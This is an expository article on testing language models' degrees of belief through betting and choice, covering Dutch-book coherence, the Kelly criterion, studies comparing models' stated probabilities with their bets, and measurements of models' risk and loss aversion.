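# Betting and choice behavior as tests of language model credences

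## What it means to test a credence by a choice

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Philosophers and economists have long tried to measure people's credences by looking at what they choose when an outcome is uncertain. Researchers have begun to apply the same method to language models, which now make decisions as well as answer questions. They ask a model how probable something is, give it a bet or some other decision that depends on that probability, and check whether its choice is consistent with its stated probability.

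A model's choices sometimes don't match the probabilities it states. Suppose a model gives a bill a 70% chance of passing this year. In a fresh conversation, an experimenter offers it a bet in which it gains 10 points if the bill passes and loses 10 if the bill fails. The model declines, even though at 70% the bet is worth 4 points on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4). In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) describe a similar case with a more generous bet. Their hypothetical model puts an event at 60% and turns down odds of 2:1, and they ask whether this shows that it lacks coherent beliefs in the first place.

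The 70% could be text with no connection to anything else the model does, or it could be a fair report from a model that avoids risk, avoids gambling, or places no value on points. Telling these apart requires some account of how belief and choice ought to be connected.

### Belief as a basis for action

Most researchers start from an account that Gillies, in *The subjective theory*, traces to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed it independently. Ramsey wrote his paper in Cambridge in 1926, and de Finetti had a complete version in Italy by April 1928. De Finetti published first, because Ramsey's paper did not appear until 1931, the year after his death.

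For Ramsey, the degree of a belief is roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". A bet is a convenient action to study because it comes with numbers attached, and he thought ordinary life was full of bets, such as walking to the station in the belief that a train will run. He also imagined a "psychogalvanometer", an instrument that would register degrees of belief directly, but no such instrument existed. He considered measuring the strength of the feeling that accompanies a belief, but rejected this because people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted. Gillies gives the example of cutting a slice of bread, which he is sure will nourish him even though he has no feelings about the matter.

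De Finetti defined credence in terms of betting. Gillies, who draws mainly on de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937), presents the definition as a small experiment. A psychologist asks Mr B to name a number q for some event. The psychologist then picks a stake S, and Mr B pays q × S in exchange for S if the event occurs. S can be negative, which means Mr B is betting against the event, and he doesn't know its sign when he names q. If he knew he would be buying the bet, he would name a low price, and if he knew he would be selling, a high one. Since he could end up doing either, he does best to name the price he thinks fair. A credence of 0.7 then means that he thinks 0.70 is a fair price for a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

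Savage argued in *Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published in 1954) that when people are asked directly what they believe, their answers show how they talk under questioning. A theory of decision has a use for the state of mind behind an answer only if it also appears in other behavior, and that behavior then offers a way to test it. In Savage's example, an experimenter offers a man a dollar for correctly picking a good egg when given one brown egg and one white egg. If he picks the brown egg, he thinks it is more likely to be good. Savage also described a middle course between asking about beliefs and observing choices, which is to ask what the person *would* do. Most experiments on language models take this course because the points and dollars in them are usually imaginary.

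Savage described one practical difficulty with testing preferences by choices, which is that acting on one choice can change the person before he makes the next. If a hot man chooses a swim over a shower and a beer, the swim cools him off, and nobody can then find out which of the other two he would have preferred while he was hot. Language models largely avoid this difficulty because an experimenter can always restart a model from the same prompt. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) do this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations so that neither answer can influence the other.

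### The expected-utility rule

A choice depends on what the agent wants as well as on what it believes. The standard rule for combining the two is to multiply the value of each possible result by its probability, add up the products, and take the action with the highest total. In symbols, the agent picks the action *a* that maximizes

Σ P(θ) × u(a, θ)

where θ ranges over the possible states of the world, P(θ) is the agent's credence in each state, and u is its utility function, a numerical scale of how much it values the result of action *a* in state θ.

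Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of kidney disease at 30% and must decide whether to order a test. If missing the disease is a loss of 4 units and an unnecessary test is a loss of 1, skipping the test has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 and ordering it has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the model should order it. The two expected losses are equal when the chance of disease is 20%. This is the decision threshold, the probability above which the agent should switch from one action to the other.

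A bet that wins *r* points or loses 1 is worth taking when the probability of winning exceeds 1/(*r* + 1), so a bet at 4:1 has the same 20% threshold as the kidney test. Smolin and Wilder used this equivalence to present one decision in several forms, and found that models often needed a higher probability before acting when the action was framed as a bet. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models they tested. A weak model may therefore refuse a bet as much because of the word "bet" as because it doubts the event will happen.

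Ramsey also ran the rule backwards, from choices to probabilities. Suppose an agent is indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble that yields B if X is true and C if X is false. Its credence in X must then be

P(X) = (u(A) − u(C)) / (u(B) − u(C))

Suppose an agent is indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble that yields B if X is true and C if X is false. If A, B and C are worth 60, 100 and 0 to the agent, its credence in X is 0.6. This is a revealed probability, the probability that would explain a choice given an assumed utility function. It depends heavily on the assumed utilities. If A were worth 80, the same indifference would imply a credence of 0.8. Ramsey, and later Savage, showed how to derive both utilities and probabilities from an agent's preferences, if those preferences are rich and consistent enough. Nobody can take a language model's utilities for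 granted, and Yamin and colleagues consider any specific utility function a strong assumption that is hard to justify.

At least three things could explain why the model refused the even bet on the bill. The credence behind its choice may be below 50%, the two outcomes may not be equally important to it, or its attitude to risk may have led it to pass up a favorable gamble.

 Unequal stakes and caution both belong to the side of preference, which is why a single refusal cannot settle what the model believes.

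### The sure-loss argument

Ramsey and de Finetti also gave an argument about which credences an agent can sensibly hold together. Suppose an agent will pay 0.60 for a bet that pays 1.00 if it rains, and 0.50 for a bet that pays 1.00 if it doesn't. Buying both bets costs 1.10 and returns 1.00 whether or not it rains, so the agent is certain to lose 0.10.

| | Price | Payout if it rains | Payout if it stays dry |
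|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Bet on no rain | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Both bets | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The agent pays 1.10 for two bets that together return exactly 1.00, so it loses 0.10 whatever the weather. If its two prices had added up to less than 1, the other party could have made a certain profit by buying both bets from the agent. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020), the example exposes an inconsistency because each bet looks acceptable alone, but nobody would accept the two as a bundle.

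The general result covers every rule of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains that an agent is open to a Dutch book if its betting prices break the rules and safe from one if they obey them. Prices that obey the rules are called coherent. Ramsey commented that an incoherent person's choices would depend on the precise form in which the options were offered, which he thought absurd.

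Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied the theorem to fifteen language models. They asked for the probabilities of various stock returns, one question per session, treated the answers as prices, and computed the largest profit a bettor could guarantee. In one especially incoherent case, a model assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two non-overlapping ranges of returns, but assigned 0.8167 to the combined range instead of the sum, 0.7833. A bettor who bought a third of a unit on each narrow range and sold a third of a unit on the combined one would make about 0.011 in every outcome. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise the figure tenfold, which is similar to the dependence on how options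 are presented that Ramsey found absurd.

However, nobody offered these bets to the models. The experiment compares a model's reports with one another, so a model could pass it and still ignore its reports when it acts. Coherence also doesn't require any knowledge of the world. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150% is coherent.

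### Three ways to read a probability off a model

A researcher needs a number for a credence before comparing it with a choice. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) distinguishes three common ways to get one and illustrates them with David Fincher's film *Fight Club*.

The simplest way to measure a language model's confidence in a claim is to ask for it. If the model writes that it is 75% confident that Fincher directed a film, 75% is its stated probability. A researcher can also ask the model a hundred times who directed the film and count the answers. Ninety-five answers for Fincher suggest a confidence of about 95%, while 40 for Fincher, 35 for Sofia Coppola and 25 for Quentin Tarantino suggest about 40% confidence in Fincher. A third method uses the probabilities the model computes as it writes. A language model writes one token (a word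 or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If a researcher asks whether the claim about Fincher is true or false, and the model gives the token "True" a probability of 0.75, then 0.75 is its token probability for the claim.

A model's token probabilities and stated probabilities can differ for mundane reasons. A token probability estimates how likely a word is to come next, which depends on phrasing as well as facts, so some of the probability that belongs with "True" may go to "Yes" or "Correct". A stated probability is generated text and can change from one attempt to the next. Yamin and colleagues add that further training may teach a model to state systematically distorted probabilities.

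How often a model gives an answer depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.75 to "True" and 0.25 to "False". At a temperature of 1, it will answer "True" about 75 times in a hundred. At 0.5, sampling squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises the figure to about 90. Near 0, it is about 100. The model is the same in every case, so it would be odd to conclude that its confidence had changed.

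A probe, a small classifier trained to estimate some quantity from a model's internal activity, is a rough counterpart to Ramsey's psychogalvanometer. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment that used probes to decode agents' beliefs before and after they reasoned. The average gap between the action an agent took and the action its decoded belief favored, given its inferred preferences, fell from 0.467 to 0.268 after reasoning. The gap narrowed even though the decoded beliefs became more spread out, and so less definite.

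### The functional reading

Getting a number from a language model does not by itself establish that the model has a credence. Keeling and Street think language models plausibly have credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive and warn that the usual measurements might miss credences even if they exist.

On the functional reading, a system has a credence if one of its states plays the role of a credence, which is mainly to guide choices under uncertainty. The philosopher David Lewis held a related view about people, that their credences are the probabilities that, together with a utility function, make the best sense of how they are disposed to behave. Smolin and Wilder draw on a similar position, which they quote from Goldstein and Lederman. On that view, a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions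 well enough.

If a model's reported credences matched its choices across many bets and wordings, that would support the functional reading, because one underlying degree of belief could explain both. A mismatch would count against this reading if no reasonable utility function or attitude to risk could explain it, because the reported number would not be what guides the model's choices. Some philosophers object to inferring beliefs from bets at all, in people or machines.

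### Accuracy, calibration and agreement

Agreement between a model's reported probabilities and its choices is different from accuracy and calibration, though it is easy to confuse with them. Accuracy is how close forecasts are to what happens. It is often measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Calibration is how well probabilities match frequencies, so if a model is well calibrated, events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time.

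Suppose it rains in a city on 30% of days. A forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a wet day from a dry one, and has a Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster who gives 90% on every wet day and 10% on every dry day is far more accurate, with a score of 0.01, but is miscalibrated because it rains on all of the 90% days. If both toss a coin each morning to decide whether to take an umbrella, their choices don't depend on their forecasts.

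Suppose someone announces a 90% chance of rain every morning, always takes an umbrella, and will buy a bet on rain at any price below 0.90. This person's words and actions agree completely, but the forecasts are very poor, with a Brier score of 0.57. Yamin and colleagues allow for this, noting that a decision maker may hold inaccurate or miscalibrated beliefs in good faith. Gillies recalls that de Finetti used to have his students set betting prices on Italian football matches and invited the porter to join in. The porter nearly always did best because he knew the most about football, but the students' prices still measured what they believed.

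For language models, the more troubling case is one where reports are calibrated but decisions follow some other quantity. Keeling and Street cite a warning from Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person. Such a model would do well on every calibration test, even if its decisions didn't match its reports. More forecasts and outcomes would not expose the mismatch, but offering the model a bet might. Comparing a report directly with a bet doesn't require knowing the outcome, so researchers can do it on questions that nobody can answer yet.

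## Comparing a model's stated probability with its bets

In the simplest test, an experimenter asks a model for the probability of an event in one conversation, offers it a bet on that event in another, and records which side it takes and how much it stakes. To compare the stated probability with the bet, the experimenter has to work out how someone who believed that probability should bet.

### The best bet at a given price

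Suppose a market sells shares in an event. A Yes share costs *m* dollars and pays $1 if the event happens. A No share costs 1 − *m* and pays $1 if it doesn't. A dollar spent on Yes buys 1/*m* shares, and a bettor with credence *p* expects each of them to pay *p* on average, so the expected profit on that dollar is

p/m − 1 = (p − m)/m

The expected profit on Yes is positive when *p* is above *m*. For No, the expected profit is (*m* − *p*)/(1 − *m*), which is positive when *p* is below *m*. The favorable side is therefore the one the bettor thinks the market underprices, which may not be the side they think is more likely. Someone who gives an event a 40% chance should buy Yes at 0.25, even though they expect the event not to happen.

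The best stake depends on the bettor's utility function. Under linear utility, every extra dollar is worth as much as the last. Each dollar staked on the favorable side then adds the same expected profit, so the best bet is all of the bettor's capital. But Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) point out in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that a single loss wipes out a bettor who does this, and that the chance of bankruptcy approaches 1 over many such bets.

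Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of wealth is worth the same amount, and the bettor holds something back. Staking a fraction *f* of capital on Yes multiplies wealth by 1 + f(1 − m)/m if the event happens and by 1 − f if it doesn't. The expected change in log wealth is

p ln(1 + f(1 − m)/m) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative with respect to *f* to zero and solving gives

f = (p − m)/(1 − m)

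When *p* is below *m*, the corresponding stake on No is (*m* − *p*)/*m*. This rule is the Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956. It gives the fastest long-run growth of wealth.

Suppose a bettor has $100 and the market prices heads on a fair coin at 0.25. Under linear utility, the bettor puts everything on heads and ends with either $400 or nothing. Under log utility, the bettor stakes (0.5 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or one third, of the capital. That $33.33 buys about 133 shares, so the bettor ends with $200 if the coin lands heads and $66.67 if it lands tails.

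A log bettor's stake also reveals more than an all-or-nothing bet, which shows only whether the credence lies above or below the price. An experimenter can recover the log bettor's credence by rearranging the formula to p = m + f(1 − m), where m is the price and f is the fraction of the bankroll staked. A stake of $20 out of $100 on Yes at 0.25 therefore implies a revealed probability of 0.40.

### Bets on open forecasting questions

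*Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compares stated probabilities with bets for seven models from 2024 and 2025. The prompt told each model to act as an expert trader with either linear or logarithmic utility, so the researchers didn't have to guess its utility function. The logarithmic version also named the Kelly criterion and gave a worked example.

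The first test used a fair coin, with heads priced at 0.25 and at 0.75, to check whether the models could do the arithmetic. The table gives the distance in dollars between each model's bet and the best one. The largest possible distance is $200, when a model bets $100 on the wrong side instead of $100 on the right one.

| Model | Linear, heads at 0.25 | Linear, heads at 0.75 | Log, heads at 0.25 | Log, heads at 0.75 |
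|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |
| Mistral Small | 0 | 0 | 17 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 40 | 33 | 33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 200 | 50 | 24 | 94 |

Six of the seven models took the favorable side every time, and Gemma took it in two of four cases. One worked example in the prompt wrongly recommended betting $13.30 on No for a trader with a credence of 0.15 at a price of 0.25, when the Kelly formula gives $40. GPT-4o and the two Gemini models still got the coin case right.

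A warm-up bet on a fair coin also can't show whether a model wrongly backs the likelier outcome instead of the underpriced one, because both sides are equally likely. A coin that lands heads 40% of the time, with heads priced at 0.25, would expose that error, because the model should back heads even though tails is likelier.

For the main experiment, Pal and colleagues took 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast future events. All the questions had opened after January 1, 2025, later than any of the models' training data, and each had at least 100 forecasters. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Nobody trades shares on Metaculus, so the researchers used the site's probability, 0.454 for that question, as the price in an imaginary market. They collected a stated probability and a token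 probability from each model, then gave it $100 to bet with.

Most models sized their bets badly. Under log utility, their bets were on average further from the best bet than if they had bet nothing or treated every question as 50/50. But overlarge bets can produce a poor average even when a model always picks the side its probability favors. If the best stake is $10 and a model stakes $50 on the correct side, it misses by $40, while a model that refuses to bet misses by only $10.

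The side a model bets on is a cleaner measure than the size of its stake, because a cautious bettor may stake less than the formula recommends but has no reason to take the unfavorable side. The models often departed from their stated probabilities here too. No model bet on the side its probability favored more than 79% of the time, under either method of measuring that probability and either utility function. The GPT models bet on the other side more often than not.

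However, each model's choice of side under linear utility had a correlation of around 85–90% with its choice under log utility, so the bets were not random. Pal and colleagues conclude that the models act consistently but don't act on the beliefs they report. This consistency need not come from a credence, since a habit of backing whichever side is cheaper would also carry over from one utility function to the other.

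The paper counts a bet as matching a model's stated probability if the model takes the side on which the market offers better odds than that probability implies. The coin test uses the same definition. For example, a model that gives an event a 40% chance and buys Yes at 0.25 has bet consistently. The paper also describes mismatches as bets against the side a model believes in, and a reader could take this to mean the side with a probability above 50%. That reading would wrongly count the bet in the example as inconsistent.

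The token probabilities are more questionable. Pal and colleagues asked each model to answer "T" if it thought the event would happen and "F" if it didn't, then divided the probability of "T" by the combined probability of "T" and "F". This measures how firmly the model gives a verdict, which can differ from how likely it thinks the event is. A model that thinks an event has a 20% chance has good reason to answer "F" nearly every time, so its token probability could be close to 0. If the price is 0.10, buying Yes agrees with the 20% forecast but contradicts the token probability. The stated probabilities don't have this problem, and the 79% ceiling applies to them too.

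### Learning from the price

A model in this experiment sees the market price only when it bets, after it has stated its probability. The price reflects the views of a hundred or more forecasters, so seeing it is a good reason for the model to change its estimate. If the bet doesn't match the stated probability, the model may still be consistent, because it learned something in between.

The obvious way to learn from a price is to move part of the way toward it. Suppose a bettor gives a weight λ, between 0 and 1, to the original credence and the remaining weight to the price. The new credence is

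p′ = λp + (1 − λ)m

and subtracting *m* from both sides gives

p′ − m = λ(p − m)

When a model moves its credence partway toward the market price, the gap between them shrinks but keeps its sign. If a model with a credence of 0.70 sees a price of 0.50 and moves halfway toward it, to 0.60, it still buys Yes. The bet that maximizes its expected log wealth (the Kelly bet) falls from 40% of its capital to 20%. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove the general result that staking a fixed fraction of the Kelly bet, as many gamblers do to be safe, is equivalent to making the full Kelly bet with a weighted average of the original credence and the price.

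Averaging therefore can't explain why the models so often took the wrong side, or how far they were from the best bet under log utility. A bet that has shrunk toward zero is never further from the original best bet than no bet at all, and most of the models were further away than that.

The price could still have caused some of the reversals in other ways. A bettor who adopts the market price as its own probability expects no gain from either side and should not bet. Economists' no-trade theorems imply that perfectly rational traders who know each other to be rational would likewise not trade. But the prompt required a bet, so a model that deferred completely to the crowd would have had to pick a side for some unrelated reason. A random pick would match its earlier report only half the time.

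A model that learns from a market price can also end up with a credence beyond that price. Suppose a model and a crowd start from even odds and see entirely separate evidence, and the model arrives at 70% and the crowd at 80%. Combining their evidence means multiplying the odds, 7:3 and 4:1, to get 28:3, or about 90%. At a price of 0.80, the model should buy No if it relies on its original 70%, but Yes once it has inferred from the price how strong the crowd's evidence is. This is probably uncommon on Metaculus questions, because the forecasters and the model have mostly read the same public information, which makes averaging their probabilities closer to the right response.

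Pal and colleagues also asked each model to form a new estimate before betting, and told it that the market was inefficient and might not reflect the true odds. A model could easily give 0.47 in the first conversation and 0.44 in the second. At a price of 0.454, it would switch sides even though it acted on its belief both times. A match rate treats this small change the same as a bet that contradicts the stated probability by 40 points. An experimenter could avoid most of this problem by asking for the probability again while showing the price, and by separately analyzing questions where the probability and the price are far apart.

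So a probability stated without the price was a poor guide to how these seven models would bet. But the models may not have been betting against what they believed at the moment they bet. They are also old now, and Smolin and Wilder found much closer agreement between reports and decisions in stronger, more recent models.

Pal and colleagues tested whether well-calibrated models bet more consistently. They measured calibration on 127 other Metaculus questions that already had answers, then correlated the models' calibration rankings with their rankings for how close their bets came to the best ones. For stated probabilities, the correlation was 0.25 under linear utility and 0.11 under log utility. For token probabilities, it was −0.46 under linear utility and −0.25 under log utility. Pal and colleagues take these negative correlations as a sign that better-calibrated models tend to bet against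 their beliefs more often.

Seven models are too few to support that reading. A rank correlation across seven models has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none of these is close to that. It is safer to conclude that a well-calibrated model did not necessarily bet in line with its probabilities.

### The size of the stake as a signal

Betting might also show how confident a model is without asking it for a probability. Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, tested this with an invented currency called LLMCoin. Six language models answered 100 mathematics and logic questions, such as whether 9,835,109 is prime. Three others, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, then predicted whether each answer was correct. They saw the questions and a short description of each answering model, but not its name.

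In the control condition, the three predictors answered only yes or no. In the betting condition, they started with a million coins and also staked between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction at even odds. They worked through the questions in four rounds and learned the results after each round. Each condition produced 5,400 predictions.

The predictors were right 81.5% of the time when they bet and 79.1% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.089). But they were right more often when they staked more. Their accuracy was 73.9% for stakes up to 1,000 coins, 76.0% for stakes up to 10,000, and 89.1% for stakes up to 40,000. Of the 170 predictions with larger stakes, only two were wrong. Todasco argues that the stake shows whether a model is nearly certain or barely leaning towards an answer, which a "yes" alone doesn't show.

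Some of this pattern may come from the order of the rounds. The predictors' accuracy rose from 75.3% in the first round to 87.2% in the fourth as they learned which models tended to fail. Their bankrolls also grew, raising the average stake they could place from about 6,700 coins in the first round (a million coins spread over 150 predictions) to about 28,700 in the fourth. Large stakes were therefore more common in later rounds, when every prediction was more likely to be right, regardless of the model's confidence in each one. Growing bankrolls could account for a good part of the rise from 74% to 89%, though not for the near-perfect record of the very largest bets.

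A small stake didn't always mean doubt, either. In one run, Qwen staked a single coin on every prediction in the first round, was right on 70% of them, and raised its stakes only after it had seen some results. Todasco also never asked the predictors for a probability, so the study shows that stakes carried information about accuracy, but not whether they would have matched the models' stated probabilities.

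Two studies from 2026 gave newer models money to bet with, but neither repeats the design used by Todasco or by Pal and colleagues. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. About a day before each match, the model searched the web, then gave its probabilities and a stake of up to $100 in pretend money in the same reply. This removes the problem of the hidden price, because the probabilities and the stake are based on the same information. But a model can choose its stake to fit the probability it has just written.

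A bettor's stake should depend mainly on the gap between its own probability and the market's, so a strong favorite deserves a large bet only if the market has underrated it. Ding and colleagues found that stakes rose with confidence for Grok (a correlation of 0.85), Gemini (0.54) and GPT-5.5 (0.53), and fell slightly for Claude (−0.20). These correlations don't establish that Grok bet more consistently than Claude. The correlation between Grok's stakes and the gap was only 0.13, so Ding and colleagues' description of its betting as "Kelly-like" seems generous. Claude put more money on outsiders and draws that it considered underpriced, which can be consistent with the Kelly rule. Claude lost 18% of what it staked and Grok made 10%, but these returns don't show whether either model's bets followed from its forecasts.

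The models' probabilities for the first-listed team correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99 and therefore left little disagreement to bet on. The bookmakers' margin averaged about 5%, so a bettor who agreed with the market should have expected to lose money on every bet and staked nothing. GPT-5.5 passed on 49 of the 104 matches and Claude on 31. Grok bet on all of them and Gemini on 103, which is hard to reconcile with forecasts so close to the market's.

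In a longer task, *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, a bankroll and years of football data, and had each one bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season five times. The models had to build their own statistical forecasts and compare them with the bookmakers' odds. Nearly all of them discussed the Kelly criterion in their reasoning, but in 9 of the 25 runs they used no principled rule for their stakes, and in 7 they wrote code for the Kelly formula but never ran it when betting. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct version, failed to call it because of formatting errors, and accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on Burnley against Luton.

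An accident like that is weak evidence of what Kimi believed, but it shows that in a long task, an experimenter can't assume a strange bet reflects a strange credence. A decision by Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to classify. Its statistical forecast indicated a profitable bet on another Burnley match, but it reasoned that the advantage was implausible given Burnley's players. It followed the forecast anyway, under instructions from Grady and colleagues not to bet on intuition. Inferring a probability from that bet would recover the statistical forecast, which Claude had just given reasons to doubt.

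## Separating what a model believes from how it treats risk

Suppose an agent has $200 and can bet $100 of it at even odds on some event. It ends with $300 if it wins and $100 if it loses. Its utility for a wealth of *w* dollars is −1/*w*, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Keeping the $200 has a utility of −1/200. If the agent's credence in the event is *p*, the bet has an expected utility of

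−p/300 − (1 − p)/100

Suppose an agent is offered a bet that wins or loses $100, and *p* is its credence that it will win. The agent is indifferent to the bet when *p* is 0.75 and refuses it at any lower credence. It therefore refuses at 0.6, even though the bet would then gain it $20 on average. An observer who assumes the agent is risk neutral, meaning that it cares only about average payoffs, expects it to accept whenever *p* is above 0.5, and so wrongly concludes from the refusal that its credence is below 0.5.

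### One choice, two unknowns

A closer look at the same choice wouldn't reveal the mistake. A refusal shows only that the agent's credence is below its decision threshold, which is

(u(200) − u(100)) / (u(300) − u(100))

An increasing utility function can place this threshold anywhere between 0 and 1. It is 0.5 for a risk-neutral agent, 0.63 under logarithmic utility and 0.75 under −1/*w*. A risk-neutral agent with a credence of 0.45, a logarithmic agent with 0.6 and a −1/*w* agent with 0.7 would therefore all refuse the bet. Economists call this an identification problem, because several combinations of belief and preference predict the same data. Repeating the bet doesn't help, since all three would refuse it every time.

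Smaller stakes reduce the error. Under −1/*w*, the threshold for an even bet of *s* dollars is (200 + *s*)/400, which falls to 0.525 for a bet of $10. An experimenter who keeps the stakes small compared with the agent's wealth can treat the agent as nearly risk neutral. But a model offered an imaginary bet usually has no stated wealth, so it's unclear what counts as small.

Lowering the stakes doesn't reduce loss aversion, which is part of prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people depart from expected utility. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) fits a version of the theory to language models in which a gain of *x* has the value x^σ and a loss of *x* has the value −λx^σ. When λ is above 1, losses count for more than equal gains. An agent with this value function accepts an even bet only if its credence exceeds λ/(1 +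 λ), whatever the stake. When λ is 2.25, a classic estimate for people, the threshold is 0.69.

Prospect theory also replaces each probability with a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ at 0.7, a 5% chance gets a weight of about 0.11 and a 90% chance a weight of about 0.78. If the agent's values are otherwise linear, it values a ticket that pays $1 on a 5% event at 11 cents, and an observer will read its credence as 0.11. Probability weighting can also add to the effect of loss aversion. At a credence of 0.6, winning gets a weight of 0.52 and losing 0.39, so the agent refuses an even bet if λ is above 1.33. Without the weighting, λ would have to exceed 1.5.

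### Gambles with known chances

Experimenters usually measure a model's risk attitude by stating the chances in the prompt. If a gamble has a stated 70% chance of paying $100, they don't need to guess the model's credence, and any choice that doesn't maximize the average payoff must come from the model's preferences or from error.

*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) measures loss aversion, λ, by holding the gain at $6 and varying the possible loss. If a model accepts a loss of $4 but refuses a loss of $5, its λ lies between 6/5 and 6/4, and the estimate is their average, 1.35.

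Models tend to show less loss aversion than people do. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), prospect theory described the choices of eight out of nine models better than the alternatives, and estimates of λ ranged only from 0.88 to 1.59. Those values put the threshold for an even bet between 0.47 and 0.61. Wang and colleagues' results for seven models varied far more. Prospect theory fit two of the models poorly, and λ ranged from 0.01 to 4.00 among the other five, which would put the threshold between 0.01 and 0.80. They attribute the lowest values to irregular choices. They also told the two reasoning models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, not to calculate expected values, which may have caused some of the measured departures from expected-value maximization.

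Models that reason before they answer seem to treat risk very differently from those that don't. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people choices built from three pairs of gambles. The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximizes its average payoff. For the leading conversational models, the correlations were below 0.5, and their choices changed with the order of the options and with whether the prompt described gains or losses.

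Even when probabilities are known, an agent's estimated risk attitude can depend on the formula used to fit it. In a choice between two gambles that only involve losses, the predictions depend on the product of loss aversion, λ, and the parameter for how decisively the agent chooses, so doubling one and halving the other predicts the same behavior. Ge and colleagues fit the human data with two versions of prospect theory that handle this differently. The risk parameter σ, where 1 is neutral and lower values mean more risk aversion, was 0.04 in one version and 0.87 in the other. Both versions fit about equally well, so the same choices could be read as extreme risk aversion or near neutrality.

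A model's attitude to risk can also change with the stakes. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that four frontier models became more risk-averse as the expected value of a gamble rose. GPT 5.6 Sol was risk neutral at $10, but at the top of the range it valued gambles at about 8% below their expected value. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to neutral throughout. Testing only at $10 would have missed the risk aversion in the more capable models.

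### Reading risk aversion from a model's scores

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, looked for risk attitudes in a model's logits, the scores that it converts into token probabilities. If a prompt asks for "A" or "B", the odds between them depend only on the gap between their logits:

P(A)/P(B) = exp((u_A − u_B)/τ)

where τ is the temperature. Economists use the same formula for a person who picks the option with the highest utility after some random noise. They have to estimate the utilities from observed choices, whereas anyone can read the logits of an open-weight model directly. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat the logits as a utility index.

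The formula applies to any two tokens, including "True" and "False", so it can't by itself show that the logits reflect a preference. Buchanan and Foster therefore tested whether the scores behaved like stable utilities.

Buchanan and Foster tested seven open-weight models and five proprietary ones, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all without extended reasoning. Each prompt gave the expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary) of two investment portfolios, and the model chose one by answering with a single letter. The portfolios came from a grid of 170, with expected returns of 2% to 18% and standard deviations of 10% to 55%. The main estimates for the open-weight models used up to 680 pairs of portfolios, each shown in both orders. The proprietary models don't expose all their logits, so Buchanan and Foster sampled these models' answers 20 times for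 each of 400 pairs, again in both orders.

They assumed that the utility of a portfolio is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is now the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the degree of risk aversion. Averaging over the two orders removes a constant preference for one position. A regression of the logit gaps on the differences in μ and in σ² + μ² then gives β.

All twelve models were risk-averse, with β ranging from about 0.003 for Qwen3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. A portfolio with a 12% return and a 30% standard deviation is better than one with a 6% return and a 10% standard deviation only if β is below 0.0066, so Qwen would choose the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one.

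These numbers describe choices within the grid and may not apply to other bets. Quadratic utility eventually falls as returns rise, and at Ministral's β it peaks at a return of about 44%. If the formula held literally, Ministral would prefer a guaranteed 44% return to a guaranteed 60% return.

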